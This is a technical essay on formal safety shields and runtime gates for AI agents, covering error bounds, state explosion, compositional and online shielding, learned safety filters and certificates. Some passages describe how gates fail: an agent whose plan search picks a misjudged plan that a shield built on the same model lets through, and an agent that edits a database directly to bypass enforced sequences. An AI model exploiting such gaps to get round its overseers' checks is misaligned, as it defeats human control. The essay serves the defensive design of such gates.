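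Suppose the model's predicted distribution is off by at most e in every state. Fix the agent's policy, including the shield's corrections. Let P(s′|s) be the true probability of moving from s to s′, and Q(s′|s) the model's estimate. Let pₕ(s) be the true probability of a violation within h steps of s, and qₕ(s) the model's prediction. In a forbidden state both are 1, and in any other state

pₕ₊₁(s) − qₕ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s′|s) · [pₕ(s′) − qₕ(s′)] + Σ [P(s′|s) − Q(s′|s)] · qₕ(s′)

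where both sums run over all next states s′. The first sum is an average of the errors over h steps, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them. The second sum is at most e, because qₕ always lies between 0 and 1. Each additional step therefore adds at most e to the error. Since there is no error at zero steps, after H steps

|true risk − predicted risk| ≤ H · e

With e = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, the bound is 0.1, so if the risk of a violation is 1% in the model, the true risk may be as high as 11%. After 10,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. A thousand steps is not many for an agent if every tool call counts as one.

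The bound is also not overly pessimistic. Suppose a model's only error is omitting a failure that occurs with probability 0.0001 at each step. The model predicts no risk, but by Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, the true risk over 1,000 steps is about 9.5%. Other errors may do less damage, such as confusing one harmless result with another, but the bound has to cover the worst case.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this bound for a shield based on a learned neural world model. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures and switches to a backup policy if too many of them contain a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that assuming a small error in every state is a strong assumption, and that their method loses the strict guarantees of classical shields. In single training runs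 of 10 million steps, the shield reduced violations in the game *Kung-Fu Master* from 427,476 to 10,936, but in *Seaquest* only from 73,641 to 40,147.

### What could keep the error small

The bound is only useful if something guarantees e. One way to get such a guarantee is to count observations. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, calculate how often the agent must have tried each action in each state. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, the number is

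(1/e)² × number of states

For e = 0.0001 and a model with 1,000 states, this requires on the order of 100 billion trials of every action in every state. If each action has only a handful of possible results, as in a grid world, the number falls to hundreds of millions. Because e is squared, halving the error takes four times as much data. Keeping the total error the same over twice as many steps also requires halving e, and so takes four times as much data. The agent has no data from situations it has never met.

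Reed and Lahijanian's smoothness assumption avoids much of this counting, because a measurement at one point also gives information about its neighbors. The assumption is plausible for a satellite, where slightly more battery power makes only a slight difference, but much less so for an agent that writes emails. Adding the word "not" barely changes an email's text but can reverse its effect, and nobody has a measure of distance between emails that reliably predicts how people will react.

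A third option is to measure the model's average error on the situations that actually occur. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez do this because the error over all states is often infeasible to measure. For five simple control tasks, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* gives certified upper limits of 0.13 to 0.65 on the average transition error. The true errors may be smaller, but with an error of 0.13 per step, H · e exceeds 100% by the eighth step.

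The average error also depends on which policy collected the data. It measures the model's accuracy where the old policy went, and a new policy may go elsewhere. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) illustrates this with an environment in which one action leads to a region where every reward is negative. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, but the policy that collects the data almost never takes that action, so the mistake barely raises the average error. An agent that plans with this model decides that the action is the best one available and takes it every time.

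Searching for high-reward plans therefore makes an agent more likely to choose a plan that its model has misjudged. Suppose the model misjudges 1% of plans, making them look both safe and unusually rewarding. A plan picked at random is probably not one of them. But 1,000 independent plans almost certainly include at least one, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose a misjudged one. A shield that relies on the same model will let it through. This can happen even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

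*Deep SPI* addresses the problem by keeping the new policy close to the one that gathered the data. Its theorem limits the gap between reward in the model and reward in the real environment, provided that no action becomes more than 1/γ times as likely as before. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Actions that the old policy never took remain off-limits, and with a typical γ of 0.99, no other action may become more than about 1% more likely. The theorem covers reward, not safety violations, but the underlying difficulty is the same. The practical algorithm replaces the strict limit with a penalty and matched or beat a standard learning method on a set of 57 Atari games.

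Learning in small steps like this requires fresh data from the real environment after each change. This is feasible in a video game, but it seriously restricts a general-purpose agent, which people want to use partly because it can come up with plans that nobody has tried.

A strictly sound abstraction avoids this problem. It includes every real transition, so the shield holds however hard the agent searches for a missing one. Intervals keep this advantage as long as they contain the true probabilities. In Reed and Lahijanian's method, the intervals widen where data are sparse, so the shield tends to refuse actions in unfamiliar situations, whereas Waga and colleagues' shield permits them. A gatekeeper that has to prevent irreversible harm would need to refuse such actions. How much a general-purpose agent could still do then depends on how much of the open world anyone can model with known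 error, which researchers dispute.

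## Why the number of states grows out of reach

Even a perfectly accurate model can be too large for the deletion loop, which has to examine every state. The number of states grows exponentially as engineers add variables, a problem known as state explosion.

### Counting the states

If engineers divide the range of every variable into 20 intervals, one variable gives 20 cells, and each further variable multiplies the total by 20. The last column of the table assumes a computer that checks a billion cells per second.

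| Variables | Cells | Time to check each cell once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160,000 | Less than a millisecond |
| 10 | About 10¹³ | Just under 3 hours |
| 20 | About 10²⁶ | 3.3 billion years |

Faster hardware barely changes this. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only two more variables in the same time.

With yes-or-no predicates, the number of abstract states grows more slowly, because each new predicate only doubles it. Five predicates give 32 states, but 50 give about 10¹⁵. Fifty is not a lot for an office agent if each file, approval and recipient needs a predicate or two.

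Twenty intervals per variable may also be too few. Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield for a pole balanced on a cart, using only the pole's angle and rotation speed. The deletion loop removed every cell on a 20 × 20 grid but left a usable safe region on a 30 × 30 grid. A shield for a bouncing ball, which also has two variables, needed 520,000 cells, or about 720 intervals per variable. It took 19 minutes to compute when the algorithm tested sample points in each cell, and 41 hours when it rigorously calculated where each cell can lead. Four variables at the same resolution would require 270 billion cells.

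Better-shaped cells can help, but there is a limit to how much. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, treat an abstraction as a form of lossy compression. Someone who knows only the starting cell can work out which paths the model allows from there. The error D is the average squared distance between the system's real path and the most distant of those allowed paths. However the engineers draw the cells, the number N that they need satisfies

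N ≥ (K / D)^(n/2)

where n is the number of variables and K depends on the system and the length of the run. Halving the typical distance divides D by four, which multiplies the bound by 2ⁿ. That is a factor of 1,024 for 10 variables and about a million for 20.

The theorem covers deterministic systems that run for a finite time without a controller. It also measures how closely the model follows the system, whereas a shield only has to separate safe states from unsafe ones, which may take far fewer cells. Some systems are also easy to compress over long runs. If a system always settles toward the same resting point, a few nested shells around that point describe its long-run behavior well, however many variables it has. The opposite extreme is a system in which nothing ever changes, so the model has to keep a record of where it started. Offices are closer to this second case, since files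 and account balances stay the same until somebody changes them.

### Games, rules and data

The time needed to solve the game is linear in the size of the game graph, so the difficulty is the graph's size. Building the graph can take even more computation than solving the game. *IMPaCT* (2024) describes a tool that constructs interval MDPs. The tool may have to calculate, for every cell and action, the probability of landing in every other cell, so the work grows with the square of the number of cells. With 160,000 cells and ten actions, that is 256 billion probabilities, each with a lower and an upper bound. If the system can only reach nearby cells in one step, most of these probabilities are zero and the tool runs faster.

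The specification adds states too. Engineers often write rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until", and the algorithm has to turn each formula into an automaton. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesizing a system from such a formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Roughly, a formula with n parts can leave up to 2ⁿ combinations of obligations to meet. Because the environment's future behavior is unknown, the automaton's states have to record which of these combinations are still possible, and there are up to 2^(2ⁿ) such sets of combinations. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and more than 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

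The rules that engineers write rarely come close to this. Alshiekh and colleagues need only four short formulas for the water tank's 602-state game. But the number of states can multiply as rules are added. Ten rules that each need a four-state automaton may together need 4¹⁰ states, or about a million, and the game pairs each of these with every state of the environment model.

If nobody knows the system's equations, the engineers also need data for each part of the model. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a construction that repeats a procedure for every combination of abstract state and action. At 100 trials per combination and ten actions, the four-variable grid needs 160 million trials. A simulator running a thousand trials per second would finish them in two days. The ten-variable grid needs about 10¹⁶ trials, which would take the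 same simulator more than 300,000 years. Even 100 trials per combination were too few in the fast-cart example. A smoothness assumption like Reed and Lahijanian's, however, reduces the number needed.

### What hidden information adds

All these counts rest on the assumption that the shield can identify the system's current state, but often it cannot. For example, an office agent cannot see what a colleague has already told a client. The standard model for such cases is a partially observable MDP, in which several states can produce the same observation.

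The shield then has to keep track of every state that fits the actions and observations so far. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, call this set the belief support. After an action a and an observation z, the shield replaces the old set B with

B′ = { s′ : some state in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce z }

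The shield permits an action only if the action is safe from every state the system might be in. Suppose the warehouse cart's sensor cannot distinguish "parked" from "slow". When both are possible, the shield permits only "brake", because "go" might make a slow cart fast. Braking parks the cart in either case, so "parked" is then the only possible state and the shield can permit "go" again.

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports, which is 31 for the five-state cart. Suppose an office agent's model has 50 predicates and the gate cannot observe 20 of them. Those 20 can combine in about a million ways, and the number of possible sets of these combinations has more than 315,000 digits. Almost none of these sets will ever occur, but some problems require an enormous number of them. Carr and colleagues note that computing a shield under partial observability is EXPTIME-complete,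 which implies that every algorithm for it takes exponential time on some inputs.

A cruder gate could record each hidden fact as true, false or unknown. Twenty facts then give 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. But these records can't capture connections between facts. If the gate is told that exactly one of two managers has approved a payment, but not which one, it can only mark both approvals as unknown.

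Carr and colleagues' measurements show how quickly hidden information makes small problems hard. In one test, an agent crosses a maze without knowing where it started or exactly how far each move takes it. It observes only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. Computing a shield for the whole maze took 18 seconds with 65 states, 10 minutes with 101 and 105 minutes with 257, and it timed out with 401. In another test, the agent flees from a faster robot and can scan the entire grid instead of moving. That model had 10,368 states, but computing its shield took only 25 minutes, so how much the agent could observe mattered more here than the number of states.

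### How far current tools get

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) reported in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that automated abstraction tools often took hours even for simple systems with four variables. Another standard technique, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, finds the safe region by solving a differential equation, and they put its limit at about five variables. They were presenting a competing method, but other researchers describe the same bottleneck.

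Small models are now quick to solve. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) compares verification tools on shared test problems, one of which is to control a patient's anesthesia. The model has three variables, 2,541 states and 16 actions. The tool IMPaCT computed a controller for ten time steps in 3.7 seconds on an Intel i9-12900 desktop processor.

A robot arm is a more demanding case. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) controls an arm with seven joints. Each joint has a position and a speed, so a full model has 14 variables and, at 20 intervals each, about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ cells. Narendra and colleagues call such a grid intractable. They model only the position and velocity of the arm's hand, which takes at most six variables. The hand's motion is also unusually simple, because the control software cancels out most of the arm's dynamics and the model treats the rest as a bounded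 disturbance.

Computing a controller took 290 seconds on a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti graphics card, including 75 seconds to build the abstraction. In simulation, the arm reached its goal every time without a violation, while four conventional methods had violations in 3.5% to 10% of trials. But the proof covers only the hand, so the elbow could still hit something. The proof also becomes invalid when an obstacle or the goal moves, so a second version recomputes the safe actions while the arm is moving, looking a limited number of steps ahead. On the real arm, each computation took 153 milliseconds on average. The arm reached its goal in 27 of 30 trials and stopped safely in the other three.

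Reed and Lahijanian's satellite shield, whose abstraction took 17 hours to compute, also used six variables. Other teams may have solved larger grids since, but each additional variable still multiplies the number of cells.

### What the numbers leave open

The exponential counts assume that every variable matters to the rule and can change independently of the others, so the practical limit of around six variables for grids doesn't by itself rule out a shield for an office with thousands. Zhu and colleagues built a shield for an 18-variable system in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. Their method searches for a formula that describes a safe region and never lists cells. A grid with 20 intervals per variable would have had about 10²³ of them. The system's structure also helped, since 16 of its variables belonged to a filter that smooths a signal.

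Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the amount of computation a shield requires depends on the specification and a very abstract version of the system, so parts of the system that are irrelevant to the specification add nothing. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore starts from a model that keeps only the relevant features. Likewise, the rule against emailing outsiders after opening a confidential file requires one bit of memory, whether the company has ten employees or ten thousand.

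Office procedures also rule out most combinations of facts. Suppose an agent handles ten purchase orders, and each goes through five steps: requested, approved, placed, delivered and paid. A yes-or-no predicate for each step gives 50 predicates and about 10¹⁵ combinations. But if the steps always happen in this sequence, each order has only six possible states, and ten orders have 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million. If every rule concerns a single order, such as "never pay before delivery", one model with six states is enough for any number of orders. A limit on total spending links the orders, but the model then needs to add only the running total, not the history of every order.

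This saving holds only if something, usually the ordering software, enforces the sequence. An agent that can edit the database directly can mark an undelivered order as paid, which makes all 10¹⁵ combinations possible again. A more capable agent is more likely to find such shortcuts, so the gate's builders have to block them or include them in the model.

In a codebase, the rule "No change goes live before it passes the tests" requires one predicate per change, however large the codebase is. "The program never reveals a customer's address" is much harder to check because it concerns what the code does when it runs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide such properties correctly for every program. A sound gate would have to reject any code it could not prove safe, including some harmless code.

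Engineers can always make a model smaller by merging more states. The model stays sound as long as they keep all the transitions, but the shield can no longer distinguish the merged states, so it can permit only actions that are safe in all of them. With a single state, the shield either permits an action everywhere or blocks it everywhere. The loss can be abrupt. In the cart-pole grid, going from 30 intervals to 20 removed every permitted action. The email rule has a similar problem. If an assistant at a law firm opens a confidential file every morning and writes to clients all day, a gate that records only that the agent has opened such a file would block all of those emails.

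Probabilistic shields can avoid this deadlock by allowing the least unsafe actions when none meets the risk threshold. If the abstraction is so coarse that in most states no action meets the threshold, the agent can keep working, but the threshold no longer limits the agent's risk.

Nothing on the internet enforces a sequence of steps the way the ordering software does. Pages change between visits, and some of the people and programs behind them are hostile. The simplest sound model treats everything outside the agent's own machine as one state in which anything can happen. This is enough for a rule such as "contact only the sites on this list", because the gate only has to check the address. But under the rule "no message causes anyone a financial loss", the shield would block every message, since any of them might lead to a loss. To let some through, the engineers would need variables for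 what recipients know, whom they trust and what they intend to do. The gate cannot observe most of these, so it would have to track every state the recipients might be in, and the model would still have to include everything a recipient might do.

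## Methods that make shields larger, and what each gives up

Researchers have found several ways to build shields for systems with too many states to list. Each method requires an extra assumption or gives a weaker guarantee.

### Coordinates that fit the motion

A square grid fits some kinds of motion badly, which is why the point circling a disc-shaped obstacle had no shield on a grid of unit squares. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by using the point's angle and its distance from the center as coordinates. The distance stays the same while the point circles, so a point that starts in a cell clear of the obstacle never enters a cell that touches it. The deletion loop then removes only the obstacle's cells.

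To build the model, the algorithm translates each new cell back into the old coordinates, calculates where the system goes from there, and translates the result into the new coordinates. It then draws an arrow from the cell to every cell the result touches. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is safe for the original system, whatever coordinates the engineers choose. However, a poor choice makes the shield too cautious.

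A good choice of grid variables can save a lot of computation. The shield for the bouncing ball needed 520,000 cells when the grid used height and velocity. Replacing height with total energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air, reduced the grid to 650 cells and the computation time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. Combining energy with height failed because these two values do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling, so the loop removed every cell.

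For the pole on a cart, the researchers knew of no helpful quantity like energy, so they ran three rounds of deletion on a coarse grid, fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the region that remained, and measured the pole's rotation speed relative to that curve. This cut the grid from 900 cells to 400. In the remaining test, where a satellite avoids obstacles, using angle and distance as coordinates cut the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300.

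All three shields used only two variables. At 20 intervals per variable, even the 800-fold reduction for the ball would allow only about two more variables. The reported times are also for the quicker method, which tests sample points, rather than the rigorous calculation that the proof requires.

Changing coordinates also assumes that somebody can find suitable ones. They can be derived from physics for balls and satellites, but there is no comparable theory of what happens in an office.

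### Splitting a system into parts

If the parts of a system do not affect one another, each part can have its own small shield. Suppose ten warehouse carts each have their own aisle and charger, and the only rule is that no battery may reach level 0. With 5 positions and 20 battery levels (0 to 19), each cart has 100 states. Together the carts have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, and a computer that checks a billion states per second would need more than 3,000 years to go through them once. Ten separate deletion loops cover only 10 × 100 = 1,000 states, which takes about a microsecond per round. The separate shields allow the same actions as a single joint shield would, because a joint action is safe exactly when each cart's own action is safe.

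The carts could also share a single charger that takes one cart at a time. A parked cart uses one battery level per step, a driving cart uses three, and one step at the charger fills the battery. A cart's local model leaves out the other carts, so to be sound it has to allow for an occupied charger at every step. In the worst case, the cart never recharges. The deletion loop therefore removes the states with the lowest battery levels, then the next lowest, and so on until no states are left.

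The engineers can make the split work with a rota that reserves the charger for each cart at every tenth step. Each local model then needs a clock with ten positions, which makes 1,000 states per cart and 10,000 in total. But the rota wastes capacity. A cart can drive during at most four of the nine steps between its turns, even if the other carts are parked and hardly need the charger. A central shield that tracked all ten batteries could give a busy cart extra turns, but it would have to handle all 10²⁰ joint states.

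Overlooking the sharing altogether would be worse. Each local model would then include a charger that is always free, so the shields would let batteries run low, and some carts would run out of power while waiting to charge. Software components can share things that are just as easy to overlook, such as a disk, a password or a spending limit.

The rota is a simple case of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part is proved to meet its own guarantee on the assumption that the other parts meet theirs. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses this reasoning to build shields for a platoon of ten cars. The front car drives unpredictably. Each of the other nine has a controller that observes the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The gap must stay between 0 and 200 meters.

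A simple split into one shield per car fails here because a car cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and a damaged car comes to a halt and can no longer control the gap ahead. Each car's shield therefore assumes that the car behind never causes a collision, which is what that car's own shield guarantees. The rearmost car has no car behind it and needs no such assumption, so the proof starts there and moves forward one car at a time. This order matters because if two cars' proofs relied on each other, both guarantees could fail together.

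Computing separate shields was much faster than computing one central shield. For three cars, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the researchers cut the maximum gap to 50 meters, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full range of gaps, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use a copy of it. The platoon has 19 variables, so a grid covering all of them, with 20 intervals each, would have about 5 × 10²⁴ cells.

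The method also worked for a chemical plant with ten connected production units, where computing the shields took less than a second. One unit may not be able to meet its customer's demand from its outside supplier alone, so its shield assumes that the units feeding it never run empty, which their shields guarantee.

Brorholt and colleagues wrote all of these promises by hand and call finding them "an art". The shields keep their full guarantee but may block joint actions that a central shield would permit.

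Some tasks need promises in both directions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a game in which two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Its shield can therefore let it through a door only if the other agents promise to stay on their plates, since otherwise the shield must allow for them walking off at any moment.

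To prevent circular errors, Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together. Their software generates combinations of promises and keeps those that pass. In the largest test environments it generated up to 12,001 combinations, and at most 390 passed. In three of the six environments, independent shields could not enforce the chosen rule without promises. The method removes the need for central control at runtime, but the check runs over the joint states of all the agents, so the state explosion remains.

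A promise is also only as reliable as the shield that enforces it. The cars in a platoon can rely on one another because one team of engineers equips them all with shields. But an agent on the internet deals with people, websites and other companies' agents that aren't bound by such promises.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A shield can also calculate risks while the agent is running, and only for situations the agent could soon face. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this between decisions. While the agent carries out one action, the shield works out which states the agent could be in when the next decision is due. For each of these states and each available action, it calculates the probability of avoiding a violation over the next k steps. By the time the agent has to choose, the shield has identified which actions exceed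 the risk threshold. The paper tests this on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, which has too many states to analyze in advance without a lot of computation.

The saving depends on how quickly the number of reachable states grows. Suppose a system has ten components with 100 states each, and at each step a component can only stay where it is or move to one of two neighboring states. After k steps, each component can be in any of up to 2k + 1 states, and the whole system in any of up to (2k + 1)¹⁰.

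| Steps ahead | Joint states to consider |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59,049 |
| 3 | 282 million |
| 5 | 26 billion |

This is far below 10²⁰, but it covers only a few steps. A language-model agent may take several seconds between tool calls, which leaves time for the calculation. But the numbers grow faster when an action has wide effects, and a single shell command can change thousands of files.

Looking only a fixed number of steps ahead gives up the guarantee of lasting safety, an objection Brorholt and colleagues raise against earlier multi-agent shields that work this way. In the example of the cart that might skid, a crash is at least two moves away once a slow cart has sped up, so a shield that looks two steps ahead permits the speed-up. One move later, the shield has no safe action left, because neither "go" nor "brake" is sure to prevent a crash. A three-step shield would have blocked the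 speed-up. Three steps are enough in this small model, but in a large one nobody knows how many are needed without solving the whole game. Model predictive shielding deals with this by permitting an action only if a backup policy can still bring the system to safety afterwards.

### Sampling possible futures

There may be too many states to list even a few steps ahead. Approximate model-based shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli tested on Atari games, instead samples 512 possible futures from its learned world model.

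A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, explains why this works for systems of any size. With m independent samples, the observed share of violations is within

√( ln(2/α) / 2m )

of the true probability in the model, except with probability at most α. For m = 512 and α = 0.05, the margin is 6 percentage points. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the method works as well for screen images as for a five-state cart. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends it from video games to continuous control.

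A margin of 6 points is enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 40% risk, but detecting rare violations takes far more samples. If an action leads to a violation once in 1,000 futures, there is a 60% chance that none of the 512 samples contains one. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples without a violation, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The shield would have to repeat this before every action. The confidence level also applies to each check separately, so over 1,000 actions, 50 estimates could be off by more than the margin.

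All of this concerns the risk in the learned model, and more samples do nothing to reduce the model's own error.

### Learning the safe region from images

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the technique with a practical limit of about five variables, calculates whether any course of action can still avoid failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, apply an approximate version of it to camera images. Their latent safety filter involves four steps:

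1. Train a world model on recordings of a robot, including unsafe ones. One part of the model compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. Another part, f, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. Train a classifier ℓ that outputs a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures.
3. Train a further network, V, by trial and error inside the world model, until it approximately satisfies the equation below.
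4. While the robot is running, use V to judge each proposed action. If the action would leave too little margin of safety, replace it with the one that V rates safest.

The equation is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

It expresses the same idea as the deletion loop. A state is good only if it is not itself a failure and at least one action leads from it to another good state.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a robot arm, where it was meant to prevent spilling the contents of a bag or knocking over objects in a cluttered space. It could supervise a learned policy or a human operating the arm remotely. A conventional shield could not easily enforce the rule against spilling, because nobody has a convenient formula for "spilled" in terms of measurable variables, so the classifier learns the rule from examples.

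Later versions make the approach more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user give a running robot an image of what to avoid. The filter treats a situation as a failure if the similarity between its latent state and the image's exceeds a calibrated threshold. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the approach from a robot arm to a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has to avoid obstacles. Its world models use camera images, laser distance measurements or both. The real-world tests compare the camera-based filter before and after additional training.

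These filters handle much richer observations than any grid can, but they give up the proof. Unlike the deletion loop, training visits only a sample of states and stops when the equation holds approximately. The world model, the classifier and V can each be wrong, and checking the equation on more samples does not reveal a failure that the classifier misses.

The filter also searches for the action with the highest predicted safety, so it has the same problem as an agent that searches for high-reward plans. If the model omits a danger, the dangerous action may have the highest V, and the filter can then replace an action with a worse one.

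### Letting AI search for a certificate

For a system that moves continuously, the certificate that an untrusted AI searches for can be a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or positive in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system is moving toward larger values of B.

The states where B is zero form a boundary that a system starting inside can never cross. The region inside therefore serves the same purpose as the set {Parked, Slow} did for the warehouse cart, but it doesn't have to be divided into cells.

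In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes certificates and other software checks them. In one example, the system has two variables, starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which makes the fence a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and a controller that pushes the system back toward the origin.

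The proof must show that the three conditions hold and that the controller never exceeds its limits. SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of formulas or prove that none exist, confirmed the controller limits and the first two conditions. The third condition, that the system moves inward everywhere on the circle, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Lean rejected the first two attempts and accepted the third.

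Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 safety and stability problems and obtained verified certificates for 81. For 63 of them, the language model's first proposal was enough. The run took two and a half hours. Only 25 of the problems had five or more variables, and the researchers had to construct most of these because the literature had few suitable ones.

A comparison with older methods shows why the check matters. Five earlier methods had produced certificates for 19 of the 51 systems they could handle. Only 11 of these passed a check without the tolerances and simplifications that the older checks allowed. The new method still requires trusting more than Lean's small core, because SMT solvers, which are large programs themselves, settled 253 of the 296 statements behind the 81 certificates.

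Each of these certificates covers only one controller. For a system that moves in discrete steps, engineers can turn a certificate into a shield by permitting any action whose every possible result keeps B at zero or above. The agent can then take any of the permitted actions, and the verified controller always supplies at least one.

These methods also assume that someone can write the system down as equations. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a general approach in which neural networks learn certificates from samples, but the final check uses "the full knowledge of the models". If the world model is itself a large neural network, the check has to cover that network too.

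Even with simple equations, checking a certificate can bring back state explosion, because the certificate has to hold in every state. If the certificate is a short formula, a solver may be able to check all the states at once. If it is a neural network, the checker often has to divide the space into smaller and smaller boxes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up such a checker with graphics processors, but reports that the computation still grows rapidly with the number of variables. In the tests in *SCORE* (2026), methods that combined neural networks with SMT solvers could not handle more than two variables within ten minutes. *SCORE*'s own method handled 500, but only for a linear system and with a statistical estimate instead of a proof.

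*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reduces verification work by checking the certificate at runtime, and only in the region the system could reach soon. As with online shielding, the proof covers only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Combining certificates

Certificates can also be split into parts. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) trains a separate controller and certificate for each part of a large network. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) also reuses certificates between systems with the same structure, and tests this on robot teams and vehicle platoons.

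Much of this work uses Lyapunov functions, which certify stability. A Lyapunov function φ measures how far a system is from its resting point, and the proof consists in showing that φ shrinks. If the system receives inputs from other parts, the condition becomes

rate of change of φ ≤ α(input) − κ(φ)

where κ(φ) is the strength of the pull back to rest and α(input) is the most that the inputs can push the other way.

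In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which ARIA funded, Capucci and Myers (2026) give general rules for combining such certificates. The rules also cover guarantees about safe states in step-by-step systems. For stability, the connected system needs what they call "enough slack" as well as local proofs.

A simple case illustrates the condition. Suppose ten parts each return to rest at a rate equal to their own φ, while each of the other nine pushes back with g times its φ:

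rate of change of φᵢ ≤ −φᵢ + g · (sum of the other nine)

Adding up the ten inequalities gives

rate of change of the total ≤ −(1 − 9g) · total

The total is guaranteed to shrink only if the link strength g is less than 1/9, in which case ten small certificates prove that the whole system is stable. If the links are stronger, this argument can't prove that the whole system is stable, even though every part is stable by itself. The threshold falls as the system grows, to 1/99 for 100 equally connected parts.

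Capucci and Myers develop the mathematics and leave practical software to future work. Their approach suits systems such as power grids, where engineers can measure how strongly the parts affect one another. The warehouse charger is a harder case because a cart using it completely blocks the other nine. In an office, one forwarded password can have a similarly large effect.

### Which methods still come with a proof

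Three of the methods can keep the full guarantee of the original shields. A change of coordinates keeps it if the engineers calculate the transitions rigorously. Assume-guarantee shields keep it if shields enforce every promise, and barrier certificates keep it if a trusted program checks them over the whole region.

Online shielding proves less, because it calculates risk exactly for the model but only over the next k steps. Sampling estimates the model's risk, and the estimate converges on the true value as the number of samples grows. Sampling reaches level 6 at best on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers, below what they call a strong guarantee. Latent safety filters are at level 1 or 2, because the evidence for them comes from tests.

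The methods with lasting guarantees all need equations or a list of transitions, while those that work directly from images have no such guarantee. Engineers can combine the two by checking each action with a learned filter and then with a proven shield, whose output is final. For the robot arm, the shield could then guarantee that the hand stays within its permitted area, but whether the bag spills would still depend on the classifier.

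## Open-ended actions: what a gate can enforce

The deletion loop tries every action in every state, so someone has to list the actions first. That is easy for a tank valve, which can only open or close, and still practical for a satellite with 35 actions. But nobody can list all the actions of a language-model agent that can send email or write code, because every possible message or program is a separate action.

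A gate can still check each action when the agent proposes it, as long as the rule also applies to actions nobody anticipated. Computer security has a theory of which rules such checks can enforce.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. For example, a monitor needs only one bit of memory to enforce the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file, which is like the office rule about confidential files.

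Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some unacceptable run never reaches a point at which failure is certain. The monitor must then either stop runs that might still have become acceptable or let the unacceptable run continue forever. Monitors cannot enforce every safety property, either. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" because it cannot stop time from passing.

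Rules about information flow differ because they compare several possible runs. Suppose an assistant that has read about a secret merger must not reveal it through the meeting dates it picks. No one can tell from the calendar alone whether it did, because that depends on which dates it would have picked without the secret. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on scheduling meetings after opening the merger file.

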